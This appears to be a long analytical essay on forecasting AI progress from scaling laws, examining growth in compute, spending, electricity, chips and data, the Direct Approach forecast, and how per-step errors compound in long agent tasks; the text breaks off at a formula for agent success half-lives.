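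By late 2026, Aschenbrenner's predictions about AI abilities had held up well, but his record elsewhere was mixed. When he wrote, the best model he cited answered about 60% of the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May 2026, reports scores of 88% for GPT-5 and 94% for a Gemini model, and says the test took about 18 months to become nearly saturated. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) grades the major predictions from the whole essay and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which has little to do with scaling laws. These grades are one forum writer's judgement, in a post written partly with AI.

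He was only partly right about what would drive progress. He expected large gains from letting models work on a problem for longer, and suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their own errors. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, later did much of this. But according to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training (everything done after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models.

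For most of the forecast period, OpenAI's gains came mainly from the driver that Aschenbrenner found hardest to quantify. This doesn't refute his claim that more effective compute makes better base models, because OpenAI's chart shows dates, not compute, and the company may have kept its models small to make them cheap to run. Cotra and Denain found that pretraining loss has since fallen much faster. The deadline for Aschenbrenner's central forecast, about the work of AI researchers, is the end of 2027.

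### The comparison with Moore's law

Branwen and Altman both invoke Moore's law. Branwen observes that animating a browser icon now takes more computation than the moon landings did. The return on each operation has fallen enormously, yet computers matter far more than they did then. Each doubling of transistor counts also required larger research teams and more expensive factories, but chip makers kept going for decades because customers would pay for the result.

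This history shows that a rising cost per step does not by itself stop progress as long as revenue rises too, which counters one argument for a plateau. It also supports Aschenbrenner's view that irregular inventions can produce a regular trend. He expected individual algorithmic discoveries to look random but add up to a straight line, much as chip progress stayed steady while chip makers repeatedly replaced techniques that had reached their limits.

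The comparison is weaker in other respects. Moore's law describes transistor counts doubling over time. A scaling law contains no dates, so it doesn't imply a regular schedule like the chip industry's. Chip makers also got exponentially more transistors from exponentially growing effort, whereas by Altman's formula, AI developers get only a linear increase in intelligence from exponentially growing resources. Their position is comparable to the chip makers' only if each further point of intelligence is worth much more than the last, which is roughly Altman's third observation.

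Moore's law also made each transistor cheaper, so a buyer could spend the same amount every few years and get a better computer. Altman's second observation is the AI counterpart. But the cost of training the most capable model has risen. Aschenbrenner puts Moore's law at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade and the growth of frontier training compute at about 5, and he attributes most of the difference to higher spending. He dates this growth back about 15 years, over which training compute would have grown at least as much as Moore's law would deliver in 50. The chip industry's long run is therefore poor evidence that AI developers can sustain a much faster pace that depends on larger budgets.

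### Prediction as the source of ability

Pachocki argues that new abilities come mostly from better prediction, which would make the choice of a scale for intelligence less arbitrary. He writes that most techniques in modern AI draw on what a model learned from prediction, although from a distance they can look like those in earlier software, each targeting a particular ability. He therefore considers progress in prediction key to understanding the course of AI as a whole.

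A model that gets steadily better at prediction over enough varied text will plausibly pick up many skills that no one designed, because those skills help it predict. For example, it can better predict the last line of a worked calculation if it can do the calculation, and the next line of a program if it can work out what the program does.

Some evidence links lower loss to better performance. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that how well language models compress text correlates strongly with their scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Raschka says OpenAI's loss figures match his impression of how well its models work in practice. He also says that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it, which fits Pachocki's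 thesis.

Pass's own result makes the equivalence between prediction and compression more exact. He proves that a next-token predictor can be turned into a compressor that preserves the order of its inputs, and vice versa, with almost no change in error. This equivalence fails for compressors in general if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which cryptography relies on. The theorem doesn't cover intelligence, so the step from prediction or compression to intelligence still rests on the correlations.

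Those correlations don't rule out other causes. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) studies reasoning models with public parameters, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ivanov estimates that among models whose base models predict text equally well, the score still rises about half as fast as it does for the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If so, roughly half of the progress came without any improvement in prediction. He is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

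The estimate weakens Pachocki's thesis as an explanation of recent progress, though a defender could answer that post-training works only because pretraining gave it something to build on. The estimate fits the forecast of steady progress better, since models' abilities could keep rising for some time even if the loss stopped falling.

A smooth fall in loss also does not show which abilities will appear, or when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the vertical axis of OpenAI's chart. Someone who fully accepts Pachocki's thesis can expect more new abilities but cannot tell from the curve whether the next 0.1-nat drop in loss will bring a better translator or an automated researcher.

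### What steady progress requires

The forecast requires compute to keep multiplying, because the half-life of the reducible loss stays constant only while compute grows by a constant factor. Adding a fixed amount each year is not enough. Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, but he based this on his claim about economic value. Aschenbrenner was more guarded, warning that developers would run out of text and progress would plateau despite the spending unless they found new methods, which he expected them to do. He also did not forecast indefinite growth, and titled an addendum "It's this decade or bust".

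The case for steady progress also depends on equal proportional falls in loss bringing equal or larger gains in ability. This is hard to test because calculating a proportional fall requires knowing the floor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with his metric. For a model like Chinchilla, a further fall of 0.05 nats would remove 22% of the reducible loss under the 2022 fit and 31% under the 2024 re-estimate.

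Ability could keep growing at the same rate despite slower growth in inputs, but only if each halving of the reducible loss brought a much larger gain. If growth in effective compute slowed from twelvefold to threefold a year, each halving would take about 2.3 times as long, so it would have to add about 2.3 times as much ability to keep the yearly gain the same.

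## Can the inputs keep growing?

The loss curve shows how loss changes with compute, so a forecaster who wants to predict progress by year also needs to estimate how fast effective compute grows. Much of the disagreement between the plateau and steady-progress forecasts comes from different estimates of that growth.

### From compute to years

As in the previous section, steady growth in effective compute gives the reducible loss a fixed half-life. In this section, g is the yearly growth factor, so g = 12 means twelvefold growth, and the growth rate in the earlier formula is ln g. Each year multiplies the reducible loss by g^(−κ). The table uses κ = 0.154, which follows from the published Chinchilla exponents.

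| Yearly growth factor g | Reducible loss left after one year | After five years | Time to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 68% | 15% | 1.8 years |
| 4 | 81% | 34% | 3.2 years |
| 1.3 | 96% | 82% | 17 years |

All three rates are possible. Ord cites twelvefold growth. If budgets stopped growing, developers would still benefit from better chips, whose performance per dollar has historically risen by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With threefold software progress, g would then be about 4. If software also stopped improving, g would be about 1.3, which most people would call a plateau.

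### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 |

The second and third rates multiply to 5.2, which roughly accounts for the first. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in training compute came from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

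The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year. If the trend continues, the largest models in 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's, while the forecasts in the report's summary suggest 125-fold growth by then without hard limits in energy, chips or data. At fivefold a year, 3,000-fold growth takes about five years and 125-fold growth takes three. A 125-fold increase leaves 48% of the reducible loss, and a 3,000-fold increase leaves 29%.

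The fivefold rate is an average since 2020, and growth seems to have been slower around 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Developers now rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't be confident how fast training compute grew in 2026.

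### How fast software is improving

Estimates of software progress, meaning progress in both algorithms and data, vary much more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an older study, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. This measures the efficiency of using models rather than training them. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold.

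Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If training compute grows fivefold, that interval puts g between 10 and 250, and the reducible loss left after one year between 70% and 43%. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate of 60-fold, but for the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Developers can do this partly by copying, for example through distillation, so the figure is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

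Multiplying compute growth by software progress also assumes that the two are independent. Ho describes experiments that give a reason to doubt this. They compared a modern transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with an LSTM, the type it replaced. To match the transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at a scale of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold. If that pattern held at larger scales, increasing compute fivefold each year would roughly double the measured efficiency gain each year, even without new inventions.

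In that case, a halt in compute growth would also slow software progress, and the result would be closer to a plateau than in the middle row of the first table. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and Ho warns that applying their results to large models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

### Better data or better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran an experiment to try to separate two sources of software progress, training recipes and data. They took one openly published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and include changes to the network's architecture and to the way training adjusts its parameters. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to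 and upvoted. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of old and new recipes and old and new data, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, because losses on a fixed text aren't comparable between models trained on different kinds of text. They repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce noise.

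At 10^19 operations, better data had improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold since 2019, and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly depended on each other, and the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is below nearly all the estimates above.

Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest models in this experiment, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a different split at that scale. Much research on models has gone into making large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and the benefit of that work barely shows in small runs. Careful filtering also matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. A large model can absorb mediocre text, and heavy filtering would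 leave so little that the model would have to train on the same text dozens of times, which hurts performance. The experiment also doesn't cover post-training or the companies' private methods.

So the 12.0 and 3.7 figures are good evidence about small open models but weak evidence about frontier models. If data turns out to be the main driver at large scale too, a shortage of good text would slow growth in effective compute by limiting both the size of training sets and the gains from improving them.

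### The money ceiling

Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about $75 billion four years later.

The companies that build most of the data centres are already near the limit of what they can pay for from their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their operations bring in. Spending was growing 70% a year and cash 23%, so on those trends the companies' combined spending would exceed their cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash, while Alphabet's would do so in early 2027 and Microsoft's not until 2028. Once spending exceeds cash from operations, a company has to cover the difference by borrowing, issuing shares or drawing down savings.

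Investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, much of it arranged while the company's annualised revenue was around $9 billion. The chip maker Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without that promise, charging 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The case study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

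The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion per gigawatt, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Together these imply a total cost of several trillion dollars. The Anthropic deals show that about one hundredth of that amount was available to one fast-growing company with strong backers. This is good evidence about whether capital will be available in 2026 and 2027, but much weaker evidence for 2030.

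The analyst consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay roughly level until 2030. With flat budgets, threefold software progress and chips improving by 49% a year, g would be about 4.5.

But these forecasts have a poor record even over a few months. The consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). In October the research firm TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The forecasts may show level spending after 2027 because analysts are reluctant to predict that far ahead.

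The size of the world economy sets a firmer limit. In its May 2026 analysis of who uses AI compute, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total tripled, which can continue only while other users have a share left to take over. Starting from a 20% share, two companies growing at that pace would use about 80% of the total within five years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's total has since grown more slowly, by 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the two companies would reach 80% in a little over three years.

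After that, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its AI investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not predict that growth in compute will stop, because even a constant budget adds chips every year, and the chips keep improving.

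### Electricity

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now approach one gigawatt, so the trend would reach ten gigawatts around 2029. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. They think current construction in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, and conclude that electricity is unlikely to stop the growth of compute this decade. However, their construction estimate supports that conclusion only for the lower half of their range.

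Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. It has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest site now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, but if the trend continued from November 2026, the record would be about 6 million by then. This shortfall is only weak evidence of slower growth, because another site may well overtake Hyperion and developers can spread a training run over several sites.

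### Chips and training time

The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which connects the memory to the processor, rather than the processors themselves. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

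New chip factories take three to five years to build, so manufacturers cannot respond quickly to demand. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Even so, Bengio and colleagues think it is possible to train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. Continuing the existing trend would require only 10,000 times, which leaves a tenfold margin if investment continues.

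Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

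### Human-written text

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text, and that some training sets already approach this size. Training sets have grown 2.5-fold a year, close to what the Chinchilla rule requires when compute grows fivefold.

The Chinchilla formula shows how much a fixed supply of text would limit improvement. With the unrounded 2022 coefficients, training once on 10^13 tokens leaves the loss at least 0.08 nats above the entropy of the text, however large the model. Chinchilla's total reducible loss was 0.23 nats, so an infinitely large model trained on all of this text would eliminate a little under two thirds of that loss.

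Developers have several ways around the limited supply of high-quality text. Patel and Han describe frontier models trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, well over ten times the estimated supply of such text, which fits their argument that large models can use lower-quality material. Video could add another 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, though a frame holds less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate training text, which works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, errors may build up as models train on one another's output.

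Any estimate of the data ceiling is weakest on how far synthetic text can replace human text. Patel and Han did not test this substitution. They see no particular reason to think it has failed, but point out that without it the main source of pretraining gains would run out, since developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Bengio and colleagues list the supply of training data after 2030 as still unknown.

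### Repeated doublings of efficiency

If money, power and chips stop growing, efficiency has to supply all further growth in effective compute. Lu makes this the centre of his account of scaling. He distinguishes logical compute, the work that enters the scaling law, from the physical resources needed to carry it out. With power P running for a time T,

P·T = C/η

where C is logical compute and η is the amount of logical compute per unit of energy. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and better software all raise η. They leave the curve where it is and make it cheaper to move along.

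Suppose a developer's physical resources stay constant and η doubles r times a year. Adding up the compute from every year so far, Lu finds that the share of the reducible loss left after t years is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r·ln 2))^(−κ)

When r is zero, this becomes (1 + t)^(−κ), because the same machines add the same amount of compute each year. The table applies the formula with κ = 0.154.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Reducible loss left after ten years |
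|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.5 (the pace of Moore's law) | 50% |
| 1.58 (a threefold gain each year) | 19% |

The first row is too optimistic because the formula counts all past compute toward the current model, but developers often start a new model from scratch. If they always did, constant resources and efficiency would bring no progress.

If budgets are fixed, Lu's conclusion that continued scaling requires repeated doublings is therefore close to arithmetic. The conclusion is too strong while budgets can still grow, because higher spending has contributed more to training compute since 2020 than better chips have. The formula also doesn't determine which doubling rate to expect. Lu converts a published estimate for image recognition into 0.75 doublings a year and another for the price of running language models into 4.1, but warns that the two are not comparable.

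An earlier version of the argument, *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), exaggerated how much scaling depends on efficiency gains. It used an exponent of 0.048 with no loss floor, and calculated that cutting the loss by 32% without efficiency gains would take about 3,000 times the computing capacity. Ord's 20th power has the same problem. With κ = 0.154, cutting the reducible loss by 32% would take about 12 times the capacity.

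### How a slowdown would show up

Loss is a poor early warning of slower input growth because κ is small. If g halved from 12 to 6, the share of reducible loss remaining after a year would rise only from 68% to 76%, and uncertainty about the loss floor could hide much of that change. A slowdown would be visible sooner in the inputs themselves.

Investment plans and borrowing costs would show a slowdown first, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If lenders began to demand much more than 8.5% for debt without a guarantor, or refused it altogether, compute growth would probably slow a year or two later. Chip sales would show it next, one or two quarters before the chips are in operation. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of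 chips, Rubin. If growth stayed well below 2.5-fold after Rubin chips shipped in volume, a lull would be a less likely explanation.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the large cloud companies had been raising their investment by 70%. If the developers' spending growth fell toward that rate, it would suggest that they were running out of other companies' compute to take over. Their total compute would still not show how much goes into training, since they also need chips to serve customers.

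Software progress is the hardest part of g to track. Outsiders can follow chip sales every quarter, but Ho's interval for software progress still runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. Researchers could repeat Patel and Han's experiment every year with the newest public data and recipes, and at larger budgets, to see whether the gains are shrinking.

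## What a small fall in loss buys

For a model like Chinchilla, a year of twelvefold growth in effective compute lowers the loss by only about 0.07 nats. There are four arguments that a fall this small can still matter a great deal. In three of them, a small gain per token or per step accumulates over a long text or task. The fourth is that the errors a good model still makes take the most intelligence to remove.

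### Compounding over a text

The probability that a model gives a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives the tokens. For a text of n tokens with an average loss of L, this product is

P = e^(−nL)

If a second model's loss on the same text is lower by ΔL, the ratio of the two probabilities is

P₂/P₁ = e^(n·ΔL)

Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats per token raises the typical token's probability by about 1%. These gains multiply, so over 1,000 tokens the better model gives the whole text e^10, or about 22,000, times the probability that the other model does.

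The arithmetic is exact, but it applies only to the probability of one particular text. At a loss of 1.92 nats per token, a particular text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of e^(−1920). Lowering the loss to 1.91 increases this to e^(−1910), which still leaves almost no chance that the model will write that text. Users rarely need one exact text, since many different answers would be acceptable, and the formula does not give the total probability of those answers.

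The ratio also does not show what the better model has learned. Suppose the text contains 14 or 15 places where the weaker model gives two continuations equal probability and the stronger one gives nearly all the probability to the correct one. Each place roughly doubles the ratio, which is enough to produce the factor of 22,000. These places could be steps in a proof or choices between British and American spelling.

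Loss also doesn't measure how mistakes build up when a model continues from its own text, because developers compute it on human text, where every prediction follows words that a person wrote. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) points out that perplexity captures only the average error per step, while accumulated errors can grow almost with the square of the text's length. For example, if each token has a small chance ε of being wrong, and one mistake spoils everything after it, a text of n tokens contains about εn²/2 bad tokens on average, as long as mistakes are rare.

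### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI use compounding to turn the loss curve into a forecast of transformative AI, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be at least as capable as that person.

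Their derivation starts by splitting the loss into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's. H(p), the entropy of the text, is the floor on the loss. The reducible loss is D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over human text. It is also the average evidence each token gives a reader trying to tell whether a person or the model wrote the text.

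Imagine an ideal judge who knows both distributions and starts at even odds. After each token the judge adds ln(p/q) to the log-odds, and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which means log-odds of plus or minus ln 9, or 2.20. The judge stops at the right answer 90% of the time and at the wrong one 10% of the time, so the average evidence at the end is 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Since each token contributes D on average, the expected number of tokens is

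n ≈ 1.76/D

Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the length of text the ideal judge needs. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* derives the same result. With Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.23, the judge needs about 8 tokens.

Real experts miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing every update by a constant "slowdown" factor. When Epoch AI's staff were polled on its value, their median estimate was 53. At that value, an expert would need about 400 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing.

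The length n is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, so each doubling of n takes about 90 times as much compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 3 million times as much. Gundlach and colleagues apply the same test to two models and conclude the opposite, that small differences in loss hardly matter.

The link to the loss is also only approximate. D(p‖q) measures the evidence in human text, but a judge who reads the model's text gathers evidence at the rate D(q‖p), which the loss does not measure. The two rates are nearly equal when the model closely matches human text, but can differ widely when it does not.

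### From the judge to a date

A forecast requires choosing how long the model must go undetected. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses writing scientific papers as the test, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for that length. The logarithmic midpoint is about 21,000 tokens. At that length, with a slowdown of 53, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.0044 nats, about a fiftieth of Chinchilla's. Reaching that loss on the 2022 curve takes roughly 10^35 operations.

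Barnett and Besiroglu consider such a figure an upper bound, because a model can be good at a task without doing it the way people do. A strong Go program, for instance, may play nothing like a human. The interactive model corrects for this by reducing the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 operations to five sevenths, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32. It then projects spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress, and transformative AI becomes possible in the model once effective compute passes the requirement. At the twelvefold annual growth that Ord cites, effective compute would grow from Chinchilla's level to 10^32 in a little under eight years, by about 2030.

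The full model draws each input at random from a range. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model originally gave a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. After several revisions, the early 2024 version gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Using inputs from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in a tournament on existential risk moved the median to 2065, and using inputs from the tournament's experts moved it to 2052. The superforecasters' inputs implied a 53% chance by 2070, but when the organisers asked superforecasters directly, they gave 3.75%.

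The forecast is still unresolved in late 2026. It gave a 10% chance of AI on the scale of the industrial revolution by 2025, which did not happen, and its median date is three years away. Its creators never had much confidence in it. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that the framework would most likely be useless for forecasting, and Epoch AI warns that the output is not its authors' overall view. By April 2025, Besiroglu expected to wait until 2045 or later, according to the listing for the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025).

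The derivation has held up better than the forecast date. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and progress since then fits that description. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming without making their text harder to tell from a person's. A model may therefore be able to do a scientist's work long before its writing is indistinguishable from a scientist's.

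The bound can also fail in the other direction, because a model can imitate the text of a task without being able to do the task. A perfect imitator of scientific papers would report plausible measurements from experiments that nobody had run. One objection on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* is that average loss could fall because a model got better at unrelated text, without getting better at science. The Chinchilla curve describes mostly web text, so it cannot rule that out.

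### Chained steps

Compounding applies to tasks as well as texts. Suppose a task consists of steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole. The chance of completing t steps is p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
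|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, H is inversely proportional to the error rate, 1 − p. In each row of the table, accuracy rises by a tenth as much as in the row before, yet the length grows about tenfold. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests made of short questions can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

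The same formula first became known through a pessimistic argument. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models were doomed on long outputs, because a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. He held p fixed as the task got longer, while Sinha and colleagues ask what happens when p rises.

Even under this formula, lowering the loss still takes a lot of compute. If the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, as in Fogelson and colleagues' argument, then H doubles each time the reducible loss halves. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, each halving takes 1.8 years. The task lengths that METR measured had been doubling about every seven months, so falling loss would account for only about a third of that growth rate. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as reinforcement learning, better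 tools or an improved ability to recover from mistakes.

A model that recovers from its errors can complete much longer tasks, even if p stays the same. If it catches a share r of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99, a model that catches nine errors in ten can complete about 690 steps instead of 69. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reviewed failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat them. In the theoretical analysis in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), errors also build up more slowly when a perfect checker occasionally inspects and repairs the text.

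Steps also differ in how much they matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or wider knowledge, and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the error rate on ordinary tokens, e_non, to approach zero as context builds up, so that reliability depends on the number of key tokens, k. If k grows more slowly than the text, success falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. But they cite evidence that about 9% of tokens are key, and if that share held at every length, success would still fall exponentially, though at a lower rate. They call their model a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has measured all its terms on one benchmark.

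### Experiments with long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave over many steps by giving each one a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

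The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns, and this benefit showed no sign of shrinking with size, although no model family had more than four sizes to compare.

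Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with a flawless record, so length alone caused part of the decline. It fell further as they added more errors to the record, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning.

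Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the record were correct, but they were still less accurate when the record contained errors. Reasoning models avoided this problem, and the accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that leaving their earlier reasoning out of the record may have protected them.

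A final test measured how many additions a model could make in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, this implies success rates per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5's limit is therefore 18 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although its success rate per step is less than 0.2 percentage points higher. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. Most of that gain came from later training and written reasoning.

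The running sum is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. Errors also spread in more realistic tests. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, problems specific to long tasks caused 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. The most common of these problems was a correct step that relied on an earlier wrong result. Models can also fail to correct mistakes they have noticed. *KellyBench* (2026), which has models bet on a season of football matches, describes a run in which the model wrote three accurate critiques of its own strategy but didn't act on them.

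Newer models show the same pattern. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for working 3D scenes. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, even though its pretraining loss was the same in both cases.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain of steps to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. In place of steps he used the minutes that a skilled person would need, and he assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each of them. Success then falls exponentially with the length of the task:

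S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

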